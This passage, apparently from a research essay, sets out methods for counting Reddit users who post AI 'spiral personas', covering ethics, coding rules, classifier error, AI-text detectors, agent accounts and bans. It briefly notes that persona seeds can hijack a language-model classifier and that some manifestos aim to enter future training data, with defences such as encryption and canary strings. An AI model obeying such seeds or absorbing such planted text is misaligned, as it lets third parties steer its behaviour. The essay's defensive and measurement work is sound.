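Some persona posters are doing well and some are in serious trouble, and a researcher often can't tell which from their posts. The commenter on Lopez's essay who had been delusional for months said that others on social media seemed to be stuck in the same state. Even a careful study can draw unwanted attention to such people. Lopez avoided discussing individual users' delusions because she didn't want to attract hostile scrutiny to them, but a reader named one user in the comments, and someone asked people not to gossip about those whose posts appeared as examples.

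Huang and colleagues argue that people who post in public still have expectations of privacy that depend on the setting. They cite earlier research on chatrooms, in which participants often objected to being studied without their consent. To protect posters, they removed identifying details and paraphrased quotations. Paraphrasing is especially important for persona posts because the wording is unusual, the same text may be in six subreddits, and anyone can paste a sentence into an archive's search box. A persona's name or row of symbols alone can identify the account. Before publishing, the researcher should search for each paraphrase to check that it doesn't lead back to the original.

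Researchers differ on whether this kind of work needs an ethics review. Huang and colleagues say that their study didn't require approval because the posts were public. Fabes submitted his study to a review board, which exempted it from full review because the data was public and de-identified. A count of persona posters is harder to exempt because the researcher gathers each account's history, judges the account, and may try to work out whether two accounts belong to the same person. Apify tells its customers not to use the data to re-identify anonymous users or for unsolicited outreach, and says they are responsible for complying with Reddit's terms and privacy law. A researcher who plans to link accounts should tell the board, and should also explain what they will do if a post suggests that someone is in immediate danger.

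Deleted posts are a harder problem. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) studied three large advice subreddits and found that users deleted roughly half of their own submissions, most within the first day or week. Persona posters may behave differently, but some will certainly regret posting. The old Pushshift archive kept deleted posts, made people take an extra step to opt out, and was slow to act on opt-out requests. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* reports that this was one of the reasons given for cutting off Pushshift's access to Reddit.

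Arctic Shift accepts removal requests, but these don't affect copies that researchers have already downloaded. Researchers should therefore check for deleted posts before the analysis and again before publication, and erase the text of any post that its author has deleted. They should keep the rest of the record, because erasing it would lower the count, especially among people who had abandoned the persona.

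A possible compromise is to keep only the date, the classification and a code in place of the username. An ordinary hash, which turns a name into a fixed string of characters, isn't safe enough because anyone can hash a list of known usernames the same way and look for matches. A keyed hash avoids this problem as long as the key stays secret. Some people will feel that even this record ignores the author's wishes, so the review board should decide whether to allow it before collection begins.

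The collection will also contain working seeds and spores, and some of the manifestos are meant to end up in the training data of future models. Putting the dataset on a public website would make that more likely. Lopez encrypts the spores she archives. The commenter who proposed a privately shared dataset also suggested adding canary strings, which are unique character sequences that let AI developers recognize a document and exclude it from training. A canary only helps if the developer looks for it, so encryption and private sharing should come first. Researchers should also avoid pasting the posts into any chatbot that may train on user input.

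Most of what another researcher needs to check the count can still be public, including the search terms, the code, the closing date and the number of new accounts from each round. The names of the smallest subreddits are an exception, because naming a subreddit where only one person posts identifies that person.

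## Deciding which accounts to count

A search like this produces a long list of candidate accounts. Some belong to persona posters, but many belong to novelists, critics, worried relatives and people having fun. Sorting them requires a written rule, so that a second person can reach the same decisions from the same posts.

### A rule for coders

Researchers call this kind of sorting coding, and the people who do it coders. Under the rule proposed here, an account is a persona poster if its posts and comments together meet four conditions:

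1. They present a particular AI character, with a name or some other fixed identity that lasts beyond one conversation.
2. The character comes from the user's own chats, or the user has adopted it, for example by running someone else's spore.
3. The account publishes text in the character's voice or speaks on its behalf.
4. The user treats the character as an individual, with no sign that it is a story, a game or a joke.

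For each condition, the coder saves a link to a post that meets it. One post can meet all four, so an abandoned introduction in an otherwise empty subreddit is enough to count the account. The user doesn't have to believe that the character is conscious. A disclaimer doesn't rule an account out either, since Lopez noticed that people who shared manifestos often added one about how little they knew about the subject.

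A persona spreader meets the same four conditions and has at least once helped or urged others to start a persona. Guides to writing spores are a borderline case. A guide doesn't count if it only explains how to preserve a persona the reader already has, because that doesn't help anyone start one.

| Excluded | Typical evidence | Count the account anyway if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction | A label such as "short story", or a subreddit for stories | The author elsewhere presents the character as a real companion |
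| Role-play | The user sets scenes and changes characters freely | One character persists and the user treats it as an individual between scenes |
| Mockery | Exaggerated imitation, or jokes about believers elsewhere in the account | The user later posts for a persona in earnest |
| Criticism or research | Quotations from other people's personas | The critic also posts for a persona of their own |
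| Product promotion | Links to an app, prices, the same pitch in many places | The seller also presents one character as their own companion |
| Worried relatives | "My sister's chatbot says..." | The relative has a persona too |

Role-play is common and the hardest of these to exclude. Among the posts about users' own bots that Fabes analyzed, 15% were mainly about storytelling or role-play. Moore and colleagues had the private conversations, but still needed many rounds of revision before their language-model coder could reasonably tell role-play from sincere statements. A coder working from Reddit posts often has only the finished manifesto.

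Relatives and friends can also write much of the material. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 reports sent to a support group, 90 of them from relatives, partners, friends or others close to the affected person. A keyword filter can catch some posts by relatives. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, removed posts that combined words about autism with phrases like "my daughter" or "my nephew". They acknowledged that the filter would miss some relatives and remove some posts by autistic writers who mentioned their families. A persona count should use such phrases only to flag posts for a person to read.

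Some accounts will remain doubtful, and forcing them into yes or no hides the doubt. Morrin and colleagues let their coders choose between present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned and explicitly absent, and counted only "present". Researchers counting accounts can similarly add an "unclear" class and note which condition is in doubt. If 700 accounts are clear cases and 150 are unclear, the researcher should report 700 as the main figure and 850 as the total including unclear cases.

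Four invented accounts show how the rule works:

| What the coder finds | Code |
| --- | --- |
| A user and "Maren" sign 11 posts together. One post gives a short prompt and asks readers to paste it into their own chatbots. | Persona poster and spreader |
| A user posts a weekly letter from "Theo", a chatbot boyfriend. Neither of them mentions awakening. | Persona poster, not a spiral persona |
| A man posts three long messages full of symbols from "Lumen", his sister's chatbot, and asks how to help her. | Neither |
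| A horror writer posts one manifesto signed by an awakened AI, in a subreddit that hosts both sincere posts and games, and never mentions it again. | Unclear: sincerity in doubt |

A keyword search would probably get two of the four wrong, because Lumen's messages have all the usual symbols and Theo's letters have none. The sister may well be a persona poster, but the coder would need to find the sister's own account, and shouldn't use her brother's post to look for her.

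### Symbols and words

Most of the known markers, including the alchemical triangles, come from *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. The triangle for fire (🜂) often stands for the AI's self-awareness, which the personas also call "the Flame", and the human partner may have the title "Flamebearer". Lopez also noted constant use of "spiral" and "recursion", and joint sign-offs that combine a row of symbols with a grand title or declaration.

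Other writers have added to the vocabulary. Gizmodo, summarizing the Rolling Stone report, lists "resonance", "lattice", "harmonics" and "fractals". Pollak and colleagues name emergence, synchronicity and crossing thresholds among the recurring themes.

The symbol ⟐ comes from a comment on *Meme-Magick v1*, a LessWrong post by Aaron, who works on AI-generated fiction. The commenter, addressed as "Adele" in a reply and presumably Lopez, wrote that spiralists use ⟐ a lot, mainly in headers, and that most uses of it on Reddit are theirs. The comment was a warning, because Aaron's project was about to generate a billion tokens (word fragments) of stories about a kindly AI being called "a ⟐". Someone replied, agreeing to pick something else. If the project had used ⟐, a search for spiral personas would also have matched anyone discussing the stories online.

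Some of these markers are much stronger evidence of an AI persona than others. Few people have another reason to type an alchemical triangle, though occultists and game designers do. Programmers routinely use the word "recursion", and people say they are "spiraling" when they are anxious. Searching for single words will therefore return mostly irrelevant posts. Requiring two different markers in the same post will return fewer irrelevant posts but miss more real cases.

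All of them favor the spiral variety because Lopez found them by reading spiral personas. They would miss most of the chatbot partners in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied, and would catch only those that wrote in the spiral style.

Markers also become outdated. The personas' style depends partly on the model, so a new model may change which words are common. Users may drop a symbol once moderators start removing posts that contain it, and outsiders may pick it up as a joke. Someone who searches with the 2025 list in late 2026 and finds half as many accounts can't tell whether people left or changed their vocabulary. To check, researchers can find some accounts in each period without using markers, such as by following subreddit promotions, and measure what share of the confirmed cases have each marker. If the share with a triangle falls from 60% to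 20%, counts based on the triangle can't be fairly compared between the two periods.

Joint sign-offs may outlast the words personas use. Lopez thinks call-signs and sign-offs exist partly to show users which part of a chatbot's reply to copy and paste. Users will still need this whatever the personas talk about, at least if they copy by hand.

### Hand coding, keyword rules and language models

A keyword rule is quick to apply and gives the same result every time. But it can't detect whether a persona belongs to the user or whether the user is sincere, the two conditions that are hardest to apply. People can judge both, but at three minutes an account, reading 50,000 accounts takes 2,500 hours.

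A language model can read all 50,000 and apply a written codebook. Moore and colleagues did something similar with 391,562 chat messages. Their codebook gave up to 12 positive and negative examples for each code, with reasons, and the model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fit each code. Over three rounds, they compared the model's answers with their own and rewrote the instructions.

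A language model may also follow a seed instead of classifying it, because a seed is an instruction to take on a persona. Fabes's program rejected any answer that wasn't in the required form, which would expose the most obvious failures. For emotional tone, it also made each model quote the words it based its judgement on, and discarded quotations that weren't in the post. A persona classifier should have to provide quotations for each of the four conditions, checked in the same way.

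Whoever does the coding, the researcher needs to know how often two coders agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each category. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, two clinicians coded each report separately before a third person settled their disagreements. The table gives the clinicians' observed agreement and kappa for four items, along with the chance agreement calculated from those two figures.

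| Item | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Belief in AI consciousness | 91.4% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Technospiritual or mystical themes | 88.7% | 79% | 0.46 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 91% | 0.27 |

The clinicians' agreement on whether delusions were present was about halfway between chance and perfect. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the reports were often too brief to show how firmly someone held a belief. Reddit posts have the same weakness, which is a good reason to leave delusion out of the definition of a persona poster. The clinicians agreed slightly less about mystical themes, so "sounds like spiralism" would probably be a poor coding rule too.

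Harm to others has the highest raw agreement in the table and the lowest kappa. Few reports mentioned it, so two coders who nearly always answered "no" would agree on almost every report even if they judged poorly. Similarly, in a broad search for persona posters, two coders who each flagged 2% of accounts at random would agree on 96% of them. It is better to test coders on a sample in which perhaps a third of the accounts are likely cases, and to publish raw agreement and kappa along with the share of likely cases.

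People agree more when the question is narrow. When Agarwal and colleagues asked people to check whether a model had correctly extracted the exchanges between a user and a companion from a post, kappa was 0.89. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), three researchers judged whether each post about Character.AI concerned motivation, communication, identity or emotion, and their agreement was between 0.60 and 0.73 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the measures and the mix of posts differ.

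Language models do about as well as people on the harder questions, but neither does very well. In the Moore study, kappa was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The model's precision also varied a lot between codes. Two of the researchers read every message it had flagged for suicidal thoughts and found that 85% were correct, compared with only 62% of those flagged for violent thoughts. A researcher should therefore measure precision separately for posters and spreaders.

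Using several models doesn't remove the problem. Fabes had three models decide whether each post was about the user's own relationship with a bot, which is close to the ownership condition here. They were unanimous on only 60% of posts, with a kappa of 0.49. A majority vote still settled practically every post, because at least two of three coders must agree on a yes-or-no question, so the final labels don't show how often the models disagreed.

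For most counts, keywords and a language model should narrow the list of accounts, and people should make the final decisions. Two coders should read each remaining account without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements.

### When true cases are rare

Even a good classifier can give a bad count if few of the accounts it checks are cases. Suppose a search covers 50,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to persona posters. The classifier has a recall of 0.80, meaning it flags 80% of the true cases, and a specificity of 0.98, meaning it leaves 98% of the other accounts unflagged.

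| | Persona posters | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 980 | 1,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 48,020 | 48,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The classifier flags 1,780 accounts, and only 45% of them are true cases. This percentage, called precision, depends heavily on where the classifier is used. In a group of 1,000 accounts where half are cases, the same classifier would flag 400 true cases and 10 others, for a precision of 98%. A researcher who tests a classifier in a spiral subreddit and then runs it on r/ChatGPT will badly overestimate its precision there.

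If the researcher knows the recall and specificity, a standard formula can correct the total. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model classifiers. The flagged accounts are the true cases that the classifier caught plus the others that it flagged by mistake. Solving for the share of true cases gives:

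true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Here the flagged share is 1,780 out of 50,000, or 0.0356. The formula gives 0.0156 ÷ 0.78 = 0.02, or 1,000 accounts. This total is correct, but the formula does not identify which of the flagged accounts are true cases.

But nobody knows the specificity exactly. Suppose the researcher believes it is 0.98 when it is really 0.97. The classifier now flags 2,270 accounts, and the same correction gives about 1,630, which is 63% too high. If specificity is really 0.99, the correction gives about 370. A mistake about recall changes the estimate much less. If recall is really 0.70 instead of 0.80, the corrected total is still about 870.

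*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in measuring how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to start correcting for false positives when their rate reaches a tenth of the measured level, and in the persona example the rate is more than half of the measured level.

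Checking the specificity by hand takes more work than people expect. If coders read 500 accounts that aren't cases and find that the classifier labeled 98% of them correctly, the 95% margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way, which moves the corrected total by about 770 accounts in each direction. The accounts must also be drawn at random from the group being counted. Moore and colleagues tested their model on a sample in which it had flagged half of the messages. That is sensible for checking a codebook, but the resulting 77.9% accuracy doesn't apply to the logs as a whole.

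*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. When only about one report in a thousand is a true case, according to the paper, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The paper therefore applies the correction only to reports that passed a first filter, about 78% of which were true cases.

In a persona count, coders can read all 1,780 flagged accounts and keep the 800 true cases, which removes the false positives. They then read a random 1,000 of the 48,220 unflagged accounts to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. If they find four, the estimate is about 190 missed cases, with a 95% range of roughly 50 to 490, which puts the total between 850 and 1,290. Reading 2,780 accounts is tedious, but the result no longer depends on a guess about specificity. Coders can narrow the range with Dobi and colleagues'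 sampling method, in which they read more of the accounts that the classifier scored just below its cut-off and give each one less weight in the estimate to compensate.

### Text written by a machine

Chatbots write most of the text on many of these accounts, so an AI-text detector could help find them, but the count would depend on the detector's settings. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran one on 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Machine-written comments peaked at around 8% in some subreddits in some months, and about 2% of active users posted all of them. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate. The study scored only texts of at least 250 tokens.

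The detector also flagged some comments in r/teenagers from before ChatGPT existed, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues think older text generators wrote them. But the detector may have mistaken repetitive human writing for machine output, in which case it could also wrongly flag posts full of chants and symbols.

Detectors work better on posts than on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested one on real Reddit text and on matching text from four models. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one, was between 0.875 and 0.966 on posts but between 0.552 and 0.794 on comments. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They excluded texts shorter than 200 characters as too short to score reliably, and they did not label individual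 texts as human or machine.

GPT-4o was the easiest of the four models to detect, in both posts and comments. It is also the model that Lopez linked to most of the early spiral personas. A count based on a detector would therefore tend to include cases from spring 2025 and miss later ones written with other models, which could make the number of personas appear to decline.

Detectors may also produce more false alarms for some groups than for others. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from autism subreddits against 1.5% from general ones. After they cut every post to 300 words, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism subreddits. The detector is old, and some of the flagged posts may really have been machine-written. Still, Lopez lists neurodivergence among the predictors of having a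 spiral persona, and a biased detector could produce that finding by itself.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't identify persona posters. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Most of that text presumably has nothing to do with personas, since people also use chatbots to fix their grammar, translate, and write advertisements. A detector would also miss users who describe their persona's wishes in their own words, because it would correctly classify their posts as human writing, yet they are persona posters under the rule above. AI authorship is therefore not one of the conditions, though a sudden change in how an account writes is a good reason to read it.

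### Accounts run by software agents

Sometimes the post is published by a software agent, a program that uses a language model to act by itself. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, is meant only for such agents, and many of them soon wrote about consciousness and founded a mock religion about crustaceans.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from those that people were prompting. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their average, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced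 range and 29.9% in between.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which is consistent with people being behind them. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% over the next few days and attributes this to autonomous agents needing no manual reconnection, which doesn't fit well with the explanation for the first six hours.

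Other work on Moltbook casts more doubt on the timing test. *Form Without Function* (2026) looked at 100 of the most active accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Yet these accounts typically acted at intervals of under four minutes, and one acted 58,995 times, which no person does by hand. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used other signs of human control, including long daily gaps and few overnight posts, and concluded that posting was mostly automated. Its overnight window follows US Eastern time, so it could mistake a person in Sydney for an automated account. Irregular timing alone doesn't show that a person was involved, and very fast posting is better evidence that no one was.

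On Reddit, it is also easy to mistake a person for a bot. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, studied the mass posting of a mushroom emoji there and noted that people also post repetitively by hand. A user who pastes one manifesto into a dozen subreddits in ten minutes may just be an enthusiastic person.

An agent's writing is also weak evidence about its owner. Each Moltbook agent has a file that describes its personality, and Li traced the popular phrase "my human" to the platform's instructions. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) codes identity claims on the site but does not verify that the accounts are non-human, and it limits its findings to the text.

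A count of persona posters should list automated accounts separately. An agent's account counts only if a person has publicly presented that agent as an individual, and it then counts towards that person. Counting agents instead of the people behind them can greatly inflate the total. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

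### Several accounts, one person

Ordinary users have extra accounts too. Some open one for each persona, and others open a new one after moderators ban the old one. Researchers should merge accounts that clearly belong to the same person before estimating the number of people.

The best evidence that two accounts belong to the same person is the user's own statement, such as "this is my new account". Without one, the researcher has to rely on the persona's name, the wording and the timing, all of which can mislead. Accounts that share a name and manifesto may belong to two strangers running the same spore. Writing style is even less reliable than usual, because two strangers who use the same model may sound alike and one person's two personas may sound quite different.

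In Li's study, the evidence conflicts on whether one person ran four accounts that wrote about a third of Moltbook's comments in the earlier part of the data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person ran all four. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and no more alike across the four than within each one, which Li admits could point to several operators.

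A cautious rule is to merge two accounts if their user has linked them, and to mark them as a probable match if two independent kinds of evidence agree, such as the same persona name and one account starting the day the other stopped. Suppose a search finds 400 accounts that post personas, including 30 pairs linked by their users and 25 probable pairs, with no account in more than one pair. Merging the linked pairs reduces the count to 370, and merging the probable pairs as well reduces it to 345. The researcher should publish all three figures.

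Researchers should match accounts using only what is posted on them about each other. Photographs, workplaces and details of family life might resolve some doubtful matches, but they would also identify the user. Ibrahim and Zaki collected no account histories because their sample included communities for grief and abuse, and they thought the risk of re-identification was too serious. Researchers counting personas can't avoid histories entirely, but they can leave doubtful pairs unmerged.

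## How bans, deletions and moves between platforms distort the count

In mid-2025, the moderators of r/accelerate said they had banned more than 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. They also reported an "uptick" in such users that month, according to 404 Media.

The figure measures enforcement in one subreddit, by its moderators' own criteria. Someone with a new theory of physics and no persona would be banned under those criteria, while a persona poster who never annoyed anyone would not. Moderators also ban the people they notice, who are probably louder than most, so the banned users aren't a representative sample of persona posters.

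The figure also can't be turned into a rate without knowing the total number of posters. A hundred bans would be 5% of 2,000 posters but only 0.5% of 20,000. The uptick could mean that more of these users had arrived, or that the moderators had started looking for them. The figure is close to Lopez's 115 cases only by coincidence, and adding the two could count the same person twice.

Bans also affect every later count, because they change where people post and which accounts they use.

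### A hundred people and one ban

The users described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* often responded to removals by founding their own subreddits. Suppose 100 people post personas in one forum, each from a single account, and the moderators ban them all. Each person then founds a subreddit, and 30 also open a second account.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communities | 1 | 101 |
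| Accounts | 100 | 130 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

Counting communities would show very rapid growth and counting accounts would show a 30% rise, though the number of people could have fallen. If 40 of the 100 people lose interest after the ban and the other 60 do everything described above, there are 61 communities and still 130 accounts, but only 60 people posting.

Other events usually push the count down:

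| Event | Later count of Reddit accounts | Later count of subreddits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderators remove posts | Falls if an account has no other persona posts | Rises if the users found their own |
| A banned user opens a new account | Rises, unless the count covers only active accounts | No direct effect |
| Users delete their posts | Falls | Falls if a small subreddit ends up empty |
| Reddit suspends an account | Falls | May fall if the account was the only one posting |
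| A subreddit closes or goes private | Falls | Falls |
| Users move to Discord | Falls | Falls if they abandon their subreddits |

These errors don't reliably cancel out. A wave of bans may first raise the count, as people create subreddits and accounts, and then lower it as Reddit closes some of those subreddits and their owners move elsewhere.

### What people did after earlier bans

Nobody appears to have followed persona posters through a ban, so the best evidence comes from hateful and misogynist communities that Reddit closed. Their members may have reacted differently from people who post for a persona, but researchers face the same problem in tracking them.

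In June 2020, Reddit announced that it had banned about 2,000 subreddits for promoting hate. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) studied people who had commented every month in at least one of the 15 busiest banned subreddits. Of the 16,540 who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit, 2,577 (15.6%) posted no comments in the seven months after the ban. That figure includes anyone who would have left Reddit in those months anyway.

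About 10% of the regulars from r/ChapoTrapHouse disappeared after the bans, compared with 32% of those from r/GenderCritical, so a researcher can't apply one standard correction to every ban. The size of the loss also depends on whether the researcher counts comments or people. Comments outside the banned subreddits fell by 32%, about twice the fall in the number of people writing them.

The 15.6% figure leaves out another 288 regulars who had commented only in the banned subreddits. None of them appeared elsewhere afterwards, and including them raises the loss to 17%. The difference could be much larger for persona posters, some of whom post only in a subreddit they founded.

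People who stay on Reddit can be hard to follow too. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) found that after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, 80% of its former users were active in subreddits at least half of which were new to them. The same was true of 40% of a random sample of users. A researcher who kept checking the old list of subreddits would have recorded many of these people as gone.

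Others move to another site, and they may be unusually committed. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed users of banned subreddits to Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Among users of the conspiracy subreddit r/GreatAwakening, those who left Reddit altogether were more active on Voat than those who used both sites, and a few zealots drove most of the new community's growth. The study found no such effect for r/fatpeoplehate.

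If persona posters behave like the conspiracy group, a count limited to Reddit would miss the most committed posters after a wave of bans. Adding a Discord count would include some of them, but would double-count everyone who uses both platforms.

A ban may also help some people leave a movement. After Reddit banned r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, significantly more new users began posting in r/exredpill, a recovery subreddit, according to *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025). Some of them came from the banned communities. A person who disappears from one subreddit may therefore be trying to leave the movement, although posting in r/exredpill doesn't prove that they have recovered.

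Attempts to rebuild banned communities on Reddit have mostly failed, according to research summarized in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). Persona subreddits may last longer than hateful ones, because Reddit has less reason to close them and someone who mainly wants a place to keep Orrin's writings doesn't need an audience.

### New accounts for old users

A moderator's ban applies to one subreddit, so the user can keep posting elsewhere with the same account. If they open a new account to get back in, outsiders will rarely know. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) cites official Reddit statistics in which moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders.

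Niverthi and colleagues studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and a new one that the same person used to evade the ban. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. A program that used such clues could nearly always match a new account to the right banned one. But moderators had already caught every evader in the data, so the researchers couldn't test the program on people who had disguised themselves successfully. Writing style is also a weaker clue for identifying people who post AI personas than for identifying Wikipedia editors.

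The evaders had been more involved than banned users who didn't return. Their original accounts had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for the others. If Reddit is similar, the people who come back under new names will mostly be committed users, so replacement accounts would inflate the count of heavy posters, and probably of persona spreaders, more than the count of people who posted once or twice.

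When people replace banned or deleted accounts or move between platforms, a count of every account ever seen is more likely to overstate the number of people than a count of accounts active in a given month. If 30 people each open a new account after a ban, 60 accounts have existed but only 30 are active at any time.

### Posts that disappear

Reddit users delete a lot of what they post. In August 2022, Reagle checked what had happened to submissions from that March. He compared the advice subreddits described earlier with a group about technology and a group about sensitive subjects such as depression, addiction and self-harm.

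| Where people posted | Share that authors deleted | Share that moderators removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology subreddits | 20% | 38% |
| Sensitive subreddits | 32% | 16% |
| r/Advice | 47% | 43% |
| r/relationship_advice | 54% | 48% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 43% | 78% |

The two columns overlap, because an author can delete a submission that moderators have also removed. Nobody has published a rate for persona posters. The figure for sensitive subreddits may be the nearest guide, since people there also post about personal experiences they may later want to hide.

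When 32% of posts are lost, the share of accounts lost from the count can be smaller, because an account is still counted as long as enough evidence survives. If each post had an independent 32% chance of deletion, someone with one persona post would have a 32% chance of disappearing from the count, while someone with three would have about a 3% chance of losing them all. Most of the missing accounts would then belong to people who had posted only once.

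Deletions aren't really independent, though, because a person embarrassed by the episode may delete 40 posts in an evening. The people Reagle interviewed had deleted posts because someone might see them on their profile, because the problem was over, or because the replies were hostile. Former persona posters have all these reasons, so deletion probably hides more of them than of people still posting.

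A deleted submission can leave an empty page behind, but Reddit removes the author's name, so a researcher can see that someone posted but not who. Reagle also found that Reddit seemed to start removing submissions from deleted accounts about 90 days after they were posted. Searching for the same posts two months and four months after they went up could therefore give different totals, even if no user or moderator had done anything in between.

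Changes in moderation can create a false trend. Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole had removed 14% of the submissions in Reagle's 2018 sample and 78% in the 2022 sample. If the same 1,000 people had each posted once in each period, a researcher counting only the posts still up would have found about 860 of them in 2018 and 220 in 2022, an apparent drop of about three quarters.

Whole communities can vanish as well. A Reddit ban makes a subreddit inaccessible and removes all its earlier posts, as *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* explains. Reddit can instead quarantine a subreddit, which removes it from search results, so a keyword search will miss it. Owners can also make a subreddit private. Reagle had to leave r/cripplingalcoholism out of his comparison because it had gone private earlier that year.

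When a subreddit closes, its old posts disappear from live Reddit, which lowers the counts for past months as well as current ones. If a subreddit closes in September, someone who searches live Reddit in October will find fewer posts from April than someone who searched in August, and the start of the boom will look smaller than it was.

### Reddit's changes in 2025

Reddit made two changes in 2025 that affect how researchers find and measure these communities. Both came during the months that matter most for spiral personas.

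On June 3, 2025, Reddit announced that users could choose which of their posts and comments appear on their profiles, as Çelebi reported in *New Reddit setting lets users hide subreddit activity* (2025). Reddit began rolling out the setting that day and expected to continue over the next few weeks, according to the announcement quoted in beSpacific's *Curate Your Reddit Profile Content with New Controls*. Neowin's *You can now hide your Reddit posts and comments from your profile* reports that users can hide their activity one subreddit at a time.

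The posts stay visible in the subreddits where people made them, so a count made by reading each subreddit in full should be unaffected. Methods that start from a profile, such as following a candidate account to its other communities, become less reliable. A researcher who used that method in both May and August would probably find fewer communities in August, even if people were posting in just as many.

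Selective hiding can also mislead coders. If a user leaves only AI subreddits visible, their earlier interests appear to have faded, which is part of the pattern Lopez describes. A user who hides only the AI subreddits appears to have recovered. Looking up the username in an archive would help in both cases, and the researcher should also test whether Reddit's API returns hidden posts.

Moderators can see more of a user's history than researchers can. When someone posts or comments in a subreddit, its moderators can view that person's full history for the next 28 days, whatever the person's settings, according to Stuff (2025) and Social Media Today. A moderator and a researcher could therefore look at the same account in the same week and reasonably reach different conclusions.

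In September 2025, Reddit replaced the member count on each subreddit's page with two figures (Tubefilter, 2025). "Visitors" is the number of different people who visited in the past seven days, based on a rolling 28-day average. "Contributions" is the number of posts and comments from the past seven days, excluding removed ones.

Reddit said that the number of subscribers often reflected a subreddit's age rather than its current activity. That's a fair criticism, but the new figures can't be used to continue the old series of subscriber counts. *My Boyfriend is AI* reported that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had more than 27,000 members, a total that could include people who had joined and never returned. If the page later showed 9,000 visitors, that wouldn't mean two thirds of the members had left. The visitor count could also exceed 27,000 after a newspaper article, because curious readers and critics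 are visitors too.

The averaging delays the full effect of an abrupt change and makes it look gradual. Suppose that a subreddit has 1,000 visitors a week and half of them leave overnight. If Reddit averages the last four weekly figures, the page will show 875 after one week, 750 after two, and 500 only after four.

Contributions are closer to what a researcher wants, but they measure posts and comments rather than people. They also fall when moderators remove more, even if users post just as much. It's best to report members up to September 2025 and visitors afterwards as separate series. If the researcher can still get subscriber totals from the API or an archive, they can extend the old series instead of joining it to the new one.

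### Growing and shrinking at the same time

The stock of persona posters is the number active at one time. The flow is the number who start or stop during a period. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

active at the end of the month = active at the start + starts − stops

Restarts count as starts here. The total number of people ever involved is a separate measure, which rises with each new person and never falls.

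Invented figures show how Lopez could be right both that the phenomenon cooled off in August 2025 and that it was still increasing:

| Month | Start | Stop | Active at month's end | Ever involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | | | 500 | 600 |
| June | 300 | 100 | 700 | 900 |
| July | 300 | 150 | 850 | 1,200 |
| August | 120 | 320 | 650 | 1,320 |
| September | 100 | 200 | 550 | 1,420 |

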